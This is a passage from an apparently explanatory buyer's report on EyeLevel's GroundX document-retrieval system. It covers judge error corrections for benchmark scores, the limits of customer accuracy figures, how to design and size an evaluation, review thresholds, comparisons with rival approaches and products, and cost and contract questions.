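Studies also disagree about whether judges more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which supports Warfield. *SLMJury* (2026) found the reverse for small language models, whose three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found them similarly accurate,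 at 92.7% to 98.3%, but very different in how lenient they were. The choice of model made the most difference, and more detailed instructions made judges stricter.

If the judge's error rates are known, there is a way to correct for both kinds of error at once. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected score = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

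Here p is the score the judge gave, r is the share of right answers it accepts, and s is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Zou and colleagues compared DocBench's judge with human graders on 200 answers from five other systems. Their totals imply that the judge rejected 3 of 90 right answers and accepted 1 of 110 wrong ones, so r is 0.967 and s is 0.991. The corrected score is (0.844 + 0.991 − 1) / (0.967 + 0.991 − 1), or about 87%.

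Other judges would give quite different corrections:

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | GroundX's corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocBench's, as checked by Zou and colleagues | 3.3% | 0.9% | 87% |
| The one in *Beyond Case Law* | 15% | 3.2% | 99% |
| An invented lenient judge | 2% | 20% | 83% |

The first row is the most relevant because it concerns the same benchmark and grading instructions. Lee and colleagues' method gives a range of about 82% to 94% after allowing for the small samples, so Warfield's 90% is possible but on the high side, and 95% is just outside the range. The stray numbers in GroundX's answers could have made the judge stricter than it was in Zou and colleagues' check, which would make Warfield's estimate more likely. EyeLevel could find out by having people grade a random sample of both the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected.

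Even a corrected score of 90% wouldn't show that GroundX is more accurate than people, because errors in the expected answers would have lowered the human score too. A strict judge would also have lowered it, if the same judge graded the human answers. The first row's correction raises the human score from 83.3% to 86%, so the gap remains about one point.

Small differences between published DocBench scores are also hard to interpret, because a lead of a point or two could come from the choice of judge model. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and *DocPilot* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o.

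### Repeating the tests

EyeLevel has made its tests fairly easy for outsiders to check by releasing the documents, code and results of the first, the collections for the second, and instructions for running GroundX on DocBench. Warfield wrote that the first test was "certainly not" the last word, and promised tests of more elaborate setups, other products and other kinds of documents, including medical and insurance files. As of December 2026, nobody outside EyeLevel appears to have published a repeat of any of the three tests.

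A useful repeat of the test would compare the current version of GroundX with rival systems tuned by someone experienced, using a language model that the customer could install. The graders shouldn't know which system wrote each answer. With 92 questions and three systems, two people could mark the 276 answers in a few days.

Because the Deloitte questions have been released, newer language models may have trained on both the documents and the expected answers. Katz was aware of this risk and kept another EyeLevel test set, based on files that visitors had uploaded, off the public web. Anyone who repeats the Deloitte test should first ask the model all 92 questions without any documents, as Zou and colleagues did with DocBench, and set aside those it already gets right.

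## Testing the system on one's own documents

Besides its own tests, EyeLevel has results from three customers, each reported as a single percentage. None of the three appears to have published its own account of how the figure was measured. The figures can't predict how accurate GroundX would be on another organisation's files, but the details missing from them are ones a buyer has to settle before running a test.

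### What the customer figures leave undefined

Valantor said in its July release that a "leading European airline" achieved "96+% accuracy" on complex questions about its policies. The release doesn't name the airline, but it is probably Air France-KLM, because EyeLevel reports 96.2% accuracy in a case study of an assistant it built for that company's customer service agents. During a three-month trial, the airline's experts wrote the questions and scored the answers by how closely they matched the source documents.

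A customer's experts are better judges than the supplier, but the case study doesn't give the number of questions. If the experts marked each answer right or wrong, a score of 96.2% could mean 25 right out of 26 or 250 out of 260. The true rate could be as low as 81% in the first case and 93% in the second. EyeLevel also adjusted the assistant's style, format and tone during the trial, and the scores rose, so the experts may have given credit for style as well as accuracy. It is also unclear whether the final score came from questions EyeLevel had already used for these adjustments.

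EyeLevel has described the 60% comparison figure in two ways. In the case study, it is the airline's target for a first trial. On a marketing page, *The GroundX platform delivers enterprise-grade RAG for your CX applications*, it is the accuracy where "Microsoft tools were stuck". Both could be true, but the page doesn't identify the tools or describe how they were tested.

The airline has said little about the trial. In Red Hat's catalogue, Karin Oskam, a knowledge manager at Air France-KLM, calls the results "truly impressive" but gives no figures. Air France describes a tool called Pamelia, which lets airport agents search its manuals for baggage limits and rules on live animals. It is unclear whether Pamelia is connected to EyeLevel's trial.

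The unnamed pet-care company that Valantor says resolved "up to 85%" of inquiries without staff is almost certainly AskVet, an online veterinary service. According to EyeLevel's case study, AskVet's digital vet, VERA, handles 70–85% of questions without a person, so Valantor used the top of the range. AskVet (2023) launched VERA as a combination of ChatGPT and 1.5 million past conversations between vets and pet owners. It promised pet brands savings of 70–80% on customer support and training, but didn't give a resolution rate or mention EyeLevel.

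A resolved inquiry may still have received a wrong answer. For example, an owner who gets bad advice about a limping dog and closes the chat takes up no staff time. Vet-AI, another pet-advice company, tested correctness directly in 2025. VetSurgeon's *Vet-AI says its veterinary triage tool outperforms Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that three vets reviewed replies to 48 simulated inquiries in a blinded test, and Vet-AI's model scored 81% for accuracy. If that means 39 right answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 90%, because the test was small.

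A resolution rate also depends on which inquiries the company counts. eGain, which sells customer-service software, reports that one client's chatbot resolved 80% of the questions it received and handled 38% of all customer contacts. If each contact was one question, fewer than half reached the chatbot. Valantor doesn't say whether its 85% is a share of all inquiries or only of those sent to VERA.

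The third customer is the utility-bill processor that takes 120 fields from each bill. EyeLevel reports that the processor's accuracy rose from 70–75% to about 99%, but doesn't name the company or define accuracy. The old figure is surprisingly low for a process that included corrections by human reviewers. ARDEM's *Utility Bill Data Extraction and Invoice Processing for a Energy Platform* claims more than 99.5% for a service in which people enter the data and check it by dual entry. EyeLevel also contradicts itself, describing human review in the new process as "dramatically reduced" in one place and "eliminated" in another.

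### Why the unit matters

If 99% is the share of fields that GroundX got right, a bill with 120 fields would have 1.2 errors on average. If errors are independent, about 30% of bills (0.99^120) would have no errors, and the other 70% would need at least one correction. For 99% of bills to be entirely right, GroundX could make only about one error in every 12,000 fields.

Real errors tend to cluster, because a crumpled or badly lit bill causes several at once. If all the errors fell on one bill in ten, those bills would have 12 errors each and the rest would have none. Accuracy per field would still be 99%, but the company would have far fewer bills to correct.

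EyeLevel's comparison could reverse if its two figures use different units. If 70–75% was the share of entirely correct bills under the old process, and 99% is the share of correct fields under the new one, then the old process would have got about 99.7% of fields right, assuming independent errors. That is better than GroundX. Nothing suggests that EyeLevel mixed the units this way, but a buyer would have to ask to rule it out.

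### Choosing documents and questions

EyeLevel recommends a small first test. Katz suggests 30 questions on 100 pages, and EyeLevel's current documentation suggests 20. Both then recommend 100 questions on 1,000 pages. A small test finds obvious faults within days, but a system that answers all 20 questions correctly could still have a true accuracy rate of 84%. An organisation deciding whether to accept the system needs a larger test, run on the installation and language model it will use. It can run the permission and leak tests at the same time.

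The home insurer from the earlier examples would first draw documents at random from its archive, spread across years, offices and document types. It would then add a separate group of its most difficult documents, such as faxes, handwritten forms and crooked phone photographs. The random group shows how GroundX does on ordinary work, and the difficult group shows where it fails. The insurer should report the two scores separately, because a combined score would depend on how many difficult documents it added.

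Claims handlers should write the questions and expected answers while looking at the original pages. If they work from GroundX's extracted text, any misreading will end up in the answer key, and answers that repeat it will be marked correct. They should also record which page supports each answer.

Katz recommends equal numbers of questions on text, tables and figures. The insurer also needs questions that draw on several documents. *RAG Evaluation* (Warfield, 2025) gives the example "What's the price of the newest house in my portfolio?" To answer it, a system has to find the portfolio, work out which house is newest and look up its price in another file. Warfield also manages a product that looks for insurance fraud, where a typical question is whether someone hired a lawyer before seeking medical treatment. The two dates may be in different documents, and a search for one may not find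 the other.

The system may fail on questions that ask for a count or a complete list, even when GroundX has read the files well. If 60 claims in March involved burst pipes, an application that reads only GroundX's default 20 results can't count them correctly. The insurer should include such questions in its test if its staff will ask them, or tell staff not to use the system for counting.

Some test questions should have no answer in the documents. Manning, the publisher of a textbook on RAG, lists declining such questions as an ability worth testing, along with resistance to irrelevant passages and to false information. The most useful of these questions are closely related to what the documents cover, like the earlier one about a detached garage, because obviously unrelated questions are too easy to decline.

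Before anyone adjusts the system, the insurer should set aside most of the questions for the final test. The engineers can use the rest to improve settings and instructions. The archive should stay in place for the final test, so that GroundX has to search the full collection.

### Fixing the marking rules

The insurer has to agree on the grading rules before anyone sees an answer. If an answer to the water-damage question gives "$500" but omits the exception for empty homes, it could count as right, partly right or wrong. Katz advises marking answers only right or wrong at first and ignoring style, which seems stricter than the grading in the airline trial.

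The test also needs a rule for grading answers with the wrong units. Warfield asked ChatGPT for the surface area of a steel beam per metre, and it gave the figure per tonne, 23, from another column of the table. GroundX had stored the right digits, 135, but labelled them with the per-tonne unit. Warfield counts GroundX's answer as correct, "though the units are slightly off". Someone ordering paint for the beams would probably mark it wrong.

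When a system extracts fields from documents, missing values and wrong values can affect its scores differently. The Government of British Columbia's *Benchmarking System Guide* defines precision as the share of returned fields that are correct, and recall as the share of expected fields that the system found correctly. If GroundX returns 115 of a bill's 120 fields and gets 112 right, its precision is 97.4% and its recall is 93.3%. F1, a kind of average of the two, is 95.3%. A supplier could call any of these "accuracy", so the contract should specify which one to use, along with the share of bills that must be entirely right.

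### How many questions to ask

The number of questions depends on the expected accuracy and the acceptable margin of error:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected share of right answers, E is the margin and z is again 1.96. To measure an accuracy of 96% to within 2 points, the insurer needs 1.96² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 0.02², or about 370 questions. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many. If the true accuracy were 90%, a margin of 2 points would require about 860 questions.

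Suppose GroundX and the insurer's chosen model answer 355 of 370 questions correctly, or 96%. The true rate is probably between 93% and 98%, according to the Wilson formula used earlier for EyeLevel's tests. If the contract requires at least 95%, this result doesn't show that the system meets the requirement. The system would need at least 360 correct answers for the whole range to lie above 95%. The insurer and supplier should agree beforehand whether the requirement applies to the measured score or to the bottom of the range.

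The margin applies only to the overall score. With about 92 questions of each kind, the margin for tables alone would be 4 points. Answers to questions about the same document also tend to be right or wrong together, so 370 questions on ten files provide much less information than 370 questions on 370 files. For extraction, the insurer should count documents rather than fields, since four utility bills contain 480 fields but at most four layouts.

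### Scoring the search and the answer separately

Because the handlers recorded the supporting page for each question, the insurer can check whether the search found it. The 370 results might look like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the passage | 343 | 7 | 350 |
| Search missed the passage | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 355 | 15 | 370 |

The search succeeded on 95% of questions, and when it did, the model answered correctly 98% of the time. More than half of the wrong answers came from the 20 questions on which the search failed, so the engineers should fix the search first. hamel.dev's *How should I approach evaluating my RAG system?* also recommends fixing retrieval before the written answers.

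The insurer should check the 12 right answers that the model gave without the right passage. The search may have found the same information on another page. If it didn't, the model answered from its training or guessed, and the insurer shouldn't count the answer as grounded. If all 12 were ungrounded, only 93% of the answers would be both right and supported.

Automatic checks can miss errors made when the system reads a document. IBM's *Result Evaluation* describes three common checks, which test whether the retrieved text suits the question, whether that text supports the answer, and whether the answer is relevant. If GroundX misread a $500 deductible as $800, the answer "$800" would pass all three because the stored text would support it. Only a comparison with the original page would catch the error.

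People can mark 370 answers themselves, but the insurer may want a language model to repeat the marking after each update. People then need to check some of the answers the model passes as well as those it fails. Suppose the model passes 355 answers and fails 15, and people find that five of the 15 were right. Correcting only those five would raise the total to 360, just enough to prove 95%. If people also check 100 of the passed answers and find three wrong, then probably about 11 of all 355 are wrong. The corrected total would then be about 349, or 94%.

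### Tracing a wrong answer

A claims handler asks what a Plus customer who was away for six weeks pays towards a burst pipe. The right answer is $1,000, but the system answers $500. An engineer checks the original page in case the expected answer is wrong, then goes through the stages in order. Most of the evidence is in the search results and the stored analysis of the document. EyeLevel's *X-Ray* lists the fields in that analysis.

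| Stage | What to compare | Possible fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Page image and raw text | The footnote about empty homes is missing | A better scan, or a model fine-tuned on similar pages |
| Splitting | Table and the boxes drawn around each chunk | The footnote is in a different chunk | Different chunk settings |
| Rewriting | Raw text and rewritten text | The rewrite omits the 30-day condition | New instructions for that step |
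| Search | Supporting passage and list of results | The passage isn't on the list | Corrected filters, fewer buckets or more results |
| Writing | Text sent to the model and its answer | The model ignored the condition | Clearer instructions or another model |

If the passage is missing from the results, the engineer can search again using words copied from it. If it now appears, the wording of the question was probably the problem. If it is still missing, a filter may have excluded the document, or the passage may have scored below GroundX's minimum.

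To test the writing stage alone, the engineer gives the model the right passage by hand. If the answer is still $500, better searching won't help. Warfield recommends swapping parts in this way, and thinks most teams spend too much time adjusting the model's instructions when the problem usually starts at an earlier stage. The invented results above fit that view, but the 12-point difference between models on DocBench suggests the choice of model can matter more than Warfield implies.

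The application has to save the evidence when it answers the question. EyeLevel usually keeps search results for only 30 seconds, and a later search may return something different if the documents or software have changed. Links to protected files can also expire, so the log should record the document, chunk and page numbers as well as the links.

After each repair, the insurer should rerun the whole set of practice questions. For extraction, EyeLevel advises changing the smallest instruction that explains an error, but even a small change that corrects the results for one supplier's bills can cause errors in another's.

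### Choosing which results a person checks

No test of this size will find every error, so important results still need some human review. Source links make that review faster. GroundX returns the page number, an image of the page and the coordinates of each retrieved chunk, which an application can use to draw a box around the evidence. The box may cover a whole table, so the reviewer still has to find the right cell. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Visual Source Attribution* (*VISA*, 2025) addresses this by training a model to mark the exact region that supports its answer.

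Confidence scores help users decide which results to check. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct answers, so that about 90 of every 100 values scored 0.9 are correct. Suppliers use similar numbers to mean different things. Box, a file-storage company, describes a score of 0.875 as roughly an 87.5% chance that the value is right. Nutrient's *Citations and confidence* warns that its own score, also between 0 and 1, is uncalibrated and isn't a probability.

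GroundX's search scores aren't probabilities. The sample output in EyeLevel's extraction guide contains only the extracted values, with no confidence scores. A buyer who wants to route documents by confidence should ask EyeLevel whether GroundX can provide a score for each field.

Microsoft's competing product assigns confidence scores to the values it extracts. Filcik (2026) explains in *From extraction to action* that a separate model produces the scores, because language models are often overconfident about their own answers. A large insurer used these scores, together with links to the source text, to cut human review by nearly half. Filcik attributes the reduction to calibration on representative documents, not to any single cut-off. To judge such a reduction, a buyer also needs to know how many of the unreviewed values were wrong.

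Even without confidence scores, a customer can pick out suspicious values for a person to check. LandingAI's *Confidence scores vs visual grounding* recommends looking for empty fields and values with no source on the page. Simple rules catch other errors by checking, for example, that the charges on a bill add up to the total and that the due date comes after the issue date.

### Setting a review threshold

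Suppose the insurer extracts the amount payable from 10,000 repair invoices a month, using software that provides a confidence score. Checking an amount costs $1.50 in staff time, and correcting an error that nobody caught costs $40 on average. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong amounts they check, so checking a wrong amount saves $36 on average. A check is therefore worth making when the chance of an error is above 1.50/36, or about 4%.

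The insurer had people check a large sample of past invoices to find the real error rate at each level of confidence:

| Confidence score | Invoices a month | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 7,000 | 0.3% | 21 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 1,800 | 2% | 36 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Below 0.80 | 400 | 40% | 160 |

The 4% rule puts the threshold at 0.95. The monthly costs confirm it:

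| Invoices reviewed | Cost of review | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $11,880 | $11,880 |
| Below 0.80 | $600 | $6,120 | $6,720 |
| Below 0.95 | $1,800 | $3,240 | $5,040 |
| Below 0.99 | $4,500 | $1,944 | $6,444 |
| All | $15,000 | $1,188 | $16,188 |

At the best threshold, staff check 12% of the invoices and about 81 wrong amounts still get through each month. If each of those errors cost $100 instead of $40, it would be cheaper to review every invoice scoring below 0.99. Rare errors can also cost far more than the average, so the insurer might have a person check every payment above $10,000, whatever its score.

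The threshold works only while the error rates stay the same. If a large repair firm changed its invoice layout and the error rate between 0.95 and 0.99 rose from 2% to 10%, another 144 errors a month would get through and the total cost would more than double. The insurer could detect this by checking 200 random invoices from that range each month, for $300. About four errors would be normal, and 20 would be a clear warning.

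## Comparing GroundX with other ways to do the job

Instead of using GroundX, an organisation that wants answers from its own documents can send pages straight to a general model, search images of the pages, assemble free software, or buy a rival product. McCamley argues for GroundX by saying that Valantor works on "the information those models can't see". That is true of files no model has been given, but less true of tables and charts. Current models can read most of those, though not reliably enough to work unsupervised.

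### How well general models read documents

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, separates access to documents from the ability to read them well. It has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, which go back to 1939 and are scans up to 1996. Leading models answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. AI agents given the bulletins averaged 34.1%. McCamley is therefore right about access, and models would presumably remember even less about an insurer's internal booklet, since the bulletins are public.

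Better parsing, the step that turns pages into structured text, also helped, but by less. Databricks' parser raised the agents' scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, or roughly five or six points. Most of the wrong answers still stayed wrong. Databricks sells the parser, and the agents used models from early 2026 that their makers have since replaced.

Surge AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, has a harder test of reading. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 questions that professionals had faced in their own work, each with its original PDF. The model receives the whole file and no tools. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each answer, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In July 2026, 30.7% of the best model's answers passed. GPT-6.1 Sol now leads Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* with 35%.

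Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran the same questions in September and got similar results. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, a point below Surge AI's figure. Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* with 33.4%. The test has only 100 questions, so gaps of a point or two between the top models mean little.

These scores understate how well the models would do in an ordinary office, for two reasons. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had failed it badly. The marking is also strict. In one example, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria on a medical question but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype of the disease.

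Partial scores are much higher. Surge AI found that the older GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria but fully passed only 25% of the tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, it would have fully passed only around 3% if its misses were spread at random. So the errors cluster in certain documents, and a customer can look for the kinds that cause them.

GroundX's document reading could prevent some of the failures that Garre and colleagues describe, but not all:

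| What went wrong | Example | Would better page reading help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row or column | A model took benefit costs from the wrong band of a staff table | Yes |
| Footnote ignored | A footnote moved one company's date and changed a ranking | Yes, if the parser attaches the footnote to its row |
| Exclusion missed | Models granted cover after a crash with a motorhome used as a residence | Only if the search also finds the exclusion |
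| Amendment ignored | Models quoted parts of a deed that a later amendment had replaced | Only if ingest records which text replaced which |
| Training preferred to the document | Every model recommended a drill bit that the manual advises against | No |

Retrieval could even make the motorhome case worse. The model had the entire policy but stopped reading too soon. A system that gives the model 20 search results might leave out the exclusion, because the clause that defines an uninsured vehicle doesn't closely resemble a question about medical payments.

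Surge AI also describes an insurance claim in which models placed a house inside a hailstorm's path, although the map showed it outside, and missed hail damage visible in the photographs. The models presented their conclusions in a tidy table, and an adjuster who checked only the table would have had no reason to doubt them.

Reading the page correctly is only part of the difficulty. Spreadsheet cells already contain text and numbers, so there is no scan to misread. Yet Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) report in *GDP.xlsx* that the best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed only 38.3% of attempts at 70 workplace requests. Many of those requests need a complete list with nothing extra in it. The tasks differ from those in *GDP.pdf*, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much bad page reading hurts results, but the scores suggest that models would fail to answer many hard questions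 even with perfect parsing.

Models do better when they can examine a picture with tools. *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test on scientific images, lets models run code and inspect parts of the image. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only one point higher.

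EyeLevel hasn't published a GroundX score on any of these newer benchmarks. A buyer can measure one for *GDP.pdf*, because Surge AI has released the questions, files and marking software. The buyer would run the questions twice with the model it plans to install, once with the whole PDF and once with the passages GroundX retrieves. The difference between the two scores shows how much GroundX helps or hurts. The files total 4,592 pages, which even a small installation could ingest in a few hours.

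### Which models can run on a closed network

Most of the strongest models on the leaderboard are online services. A closed network needs a model whose maker has released its weights or will install it on the customer's premises.

| Model | *GDP.pdf* score | On a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35% | No, for ordinary customers |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.4% | No, for ordinary customers |
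| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4% | Possibly, through Google's air-gapped hardware |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.8% | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | 19% | Probably |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 2% | Yes |

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, have usually released their models' weights, so a customer could probably run those models offline, but would need to check the exact version and its licence. Alibaba has released many Qwen models but has usually offered the "Max" versions only online, so the customer may not be able to run Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 23.2%, offline.

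Model size is another obstacle. Moonshot's earlier K2 models have about a trillion parameters, while the larger Llama model that Red Hat runs on two A100s has 70 billion. A customer with two GPUs may have to choose a model from the bottom of the table.

The case for GroundX is strongest on a small closed installation. A weak model that misreads a table in a picture may still answer correctly from a clear sentence about the table, so separate page reading should matter more there than it does for a customer with GPT-6.1 Sol. But GroundX's own descriptions come from a model that fits in 40 GB of GPU memory. Muse Glimmer 30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that could fit in that space if compressed, scores 11.8% on *GDP.pdf*. EyeLevel's model may do much better than that score suggests, because it has extra training for describing pages, which is easier than answering a professional's whole question.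 The two-way test described above would show whether it does.

### Sending the pages straight to a model

In the simplest alternative, an application sends the page images and the question to a vision-language model, with no ingest or search step. There are no stored descriptions that could contain errors, and a new document is usable as soon as it arrives.

This works best when the user already knows which file matters. A claims handler with a 40-page claim open can ask about all of it, and the model can compare page 3 with page 38 even if no search would have connected them. Garre and colleagues found that length predicted difficulty poorly, and some of their hardest questions were about a single table.

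Direct reading fails when the answer could be in any of a hundred thousand files. It also leaves nothing to inspect after a wrong answer, so an engineer can only ask again or try another model. With GroundX, the engineer can check whether the stored text includes the footnote.

### Searching pictures of pages

ColPali, a model released in 2024, makes it possible to search page images without first turning them into text. It divides each page into a grid of small patches and produces an embedding for every patch. When a question arrives, the model also produces an embedding for each word or part of a word. The page's score is:

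score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of one piece of the question and pⱼ is the embedding of one patch. The software finds the best-matching patch for each piece of the question, then adds up the scores of those matches.

In an invented example, a handler searches for "Plus water deductible":

| Page | "Plus" | "water" | "deductible" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of deductibles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
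| Rule on reporting burst pipes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The table ranks first because the method matches each part of the question separately. A single embedding for a whole passage can obscure the fact that the passage doesn't mention the question's subject, as happened in the earlier example where the reporting rule ranked first.

The application then sends the best pages, with their original columns, arrows and footnotes, to a vision-language model. Because no model describes the flow chart during ingest, its arrows can't be swapped at that stage. The method suits engineering drawings, slides and charts, whose meaning is hard to describe in advance.

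The embeddings take a lot of space. The original ColPali stores about 1,030 vectors of 128 numbers for each page. At two bytes per number, that is 264 KB a page, or 264 GB for a million pages. One ordinary vector of 1,536 numbers takes about 6 KB at four bytes per number. Later models in this family can compress or merge the vectors, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Small print is also a risk. The original model shrinks each page to 448 by 448 pixels, which would make the insurer's footnote about empty homes illegible. The search could still find the page through the table's larger headings, and the answering model could then read the footnote from a sharper copy. But a search for words that appear only in the footnote would miss the page. Newer versions accept larger images. A customer would still want to add keyword search for policy numbers and part codes.

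### Building a system from open parts

Docling (which began at IBM), MinerU (from a Shanghai research laboratory) and olmOCR (from the Allen Institute for AI) are free tools that turn PDFs into structured text. An organisation can install one on its own machines, load the output into a search engine such as OpenSearch, and add a model to write the answers. It then controls the whole system and can replace any part.

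LlamaIndex's *Introducing OpenDocRouter*, a company post from October 2026, reports that Hugging Face has thousands of OCR models. It also introduces an online service that runs many parsers, including a recent version of MinerU, through one interface. A closed site couldn't use the service itself, but its engineers could use it to compare parsers on invented or public documents and then install the best one locally. LlamaIndex also offers LiteParse, a free parser that runs locally without a vision-language model. It should be fast, but without such a model it is unlikely to describe a flow chart.

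The software is free, but the customer has to pay for the labour. LlamaIndex, which sells a product that does this work, says it usually includes writing prompts, managing installations and testing new models. The customer also has to build permissions, source links, logs and a way to delete documents.

Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year. Two engineers spend six months building the system, which then takes a quarter of one engineer's time to maintain beyond what GroundX would need. Over four years that comes to $400,000, or $100,000 a year. GroundX would be cheaper if its licence cost less than that and it performed as well. An organisation that already runs its own search engine would spend less on building and might need only a parser. It could compare free parsers with GroundX's ingest-only mode on a few hundred of its own pages.

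### Rival products that run without a connection

Large companies sell parts of the same service for closed networks. Google made its Gemini models generally available on air-gapped hardware in August 2025. Microsoft has offered approved customers versions of some of its document-reading containers that run offline. A smaller seller offers the *Pragatix Private AI Suite*, which its AWS Marketplace listing describes as a chatbot for company documents that uses open-source models and can run without an internet connection.

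| Product | What can run disconnected | What a buyer should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's hardware | A strong general model | Which Gemini version, how much hardware, and whether document search is included |
| Microsoft's containers | Extraction of text and tables | What to use for search and answers, and how to renew the licence offline |
| Pragatix | Document chatbot, search, database agent and coding assistant | How well it reads tables, scans and drawings |
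| GroundX | Document reading and search | Which language model to install for the answers |

Google's offer suits an organisation that wants a leading model and can afford dedicated hardware. Microsoft's containers suit one that mainly needs to extract fields from forms and already has software to receive them. Pragatix is the closest to GroundX in scope, and a buyer could test both on the same 370 questions.

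*GroundX RAG on Prem*, a version of EyeLevel's home page from before the purchase, calls GroundX "the world's only RAG designed to run in your secure data center". Pragatix is now a counterexample, but its marketplace listing has no date, so it may not have existed when EyeLevel wrote the line. Another sentence on the home page limits the claim to "high performance RAG", but EyeLevel doesn't define high performance, so nobody can check the claim.

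EyeLevel's *RAG On-Prem* claims that GroundX is the only RAG platform built on Kubernetes and fine-tuned open-source models. Red Hat's chatbot quickstart also runs on Kubernetes with open models, but it is a demonstration and its models aren't fine-tuned for the purpose, so EyeLevel could argue that it doesn't count. Even so, fine-tuning an open model and installing it on Kubernetes is ordinary engineering that any customer can do, so a buyer shouldn't pay extra for the combination.

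### What the options cost

This example uses the 1,146 Deloitte pages from EyeLevel's first accuracy test. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5's prices as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing text the model has already processed in a cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.20 per million. The token counts are assumptions: 1,500 per page image, 300 per text passage and 500 per answer.

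| What the model receives | Input tokens | Cost per question | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,146 pages | 1,719,000 | $6.89 | $6,886 |
| All 1,146 pages, kept in a cache | 1,719,000 | $0.35 after the first | $362 |
| Five page images found by a search | 7,500 | $0.04 | $40 |
| 20 text passages found by a search | 6,000 | $0.03 | $34 |

Reading the whole collection costs about 200 times as much as retrieving passages, or ten times as much with a cache. Caches expire soon after their last use, so the second row applies only if questions arrive steadily. The collection's 1.7 million tokens may also be more than the model accepts at once. The application would then have to split the collection and combine several answers.

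Retrieval also has an ingest cost. If a hosted model read each page once and wrote 700 tokens about it, ingest would cost $0.02 per page and $23 for the collection. Retrieval would then be cheaper from the fourth question on without a cache, and after about 46 questions with one.

A customer that already has good search can send the model five original pages as images instead of 20 text passages for under a cent more per question. Reading a whole 40-page claim costs about $0.25, which is small compared with the cost of a claims handler's time. If the model reasons at length before answering, another 5,000 output tokens would add $0.10 to the cost of every option and make the relative cost differences smaller.

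An organisation with a large archive might consider owning the hardware. Suppose GPU servers cost $120,000 and last four years, power and space cost $6,000 a year, and a quarter of an engineer's time costs $50,000 a year. Running the servers would then cost $86,000 a year, including the purchase price spread over four years but not any GroundX licence. Suppose also that the servers match the setup that EyeLevel claims can process nearly a million pages a month. The table compares them with Opus 5.5 and with a specialised parsing service at an invented price of $2 per 1,000 pages.

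| Pages a year | Opus 5.5, $20 per 1,000 | Specialised service, $2 per 1,000 | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20,000 | $2,000 | $86,000 |
| 11 million | $220,000 | $22,000 | $86,000 |

For a single archive of a million pages, either service is much cheaper than owning the hardware. The second row roughly matches the health insurer with 30,000 new pages a day. Running its own hardware would cost the insurer $134,000 a year less than using Opus 5.5, so that is the most it should pay annually for a GroundX licence if cost were the only consideration. Owning the hardware wouldn't be cheaper than the specialised service until volume reached about 43 million pages a year.

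An organisation that may not upload its files does not have this choice and must pay the difference to keep them in-house. It can reduce that extra cost if it already owns GPUs that are idle at night. Prices also change quickly. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than the model it replaced, so a buyer should redo these calculations with current quotes.

### What to ask before signing

EyeLevel gives no price for running GroundX on a customer's own machines. Its pricing page, *Build enterprise-grade RAG on our managed cloud or your cloud*, offers a quote instead. The buyer should ask whether the fee depends on pages, GPUs or users. A per-page fee is awkward on an air-gapped network because someone has to carry usage reports out, and those reports need the same review as any other file that leaves. The contract should also limit price rises at renewal and rule out charging twice for the same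 pages if an update forces the customer to reprocess its archive.

A consultant who recommends GroundX may have a financial interest in the sale. EyeLevel offers resellers a percentage of sales for as long as the customer's contract lasts. This arrangement is common, but a buyer has good reason to ask its adviser about it before relying on the recommendation.

The commercial licence includes updates and support, but EyeLevel doesn't state how long it will support each version. A closed site that updates twice a year needs a fixed support period, such as three years of security fixes for every major version, and a deadline for fixing serious flaws. Since EyeLevel has just changed owners, the contract should cover another change. The customer could ask for the right to leave without penalty, or to keep its existing terms, if Valantor sells EyeLevel or merges GroundX into another product. If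 only EyeLevel signs the contract, Valantor should guarantee EyeLevel's obligations.

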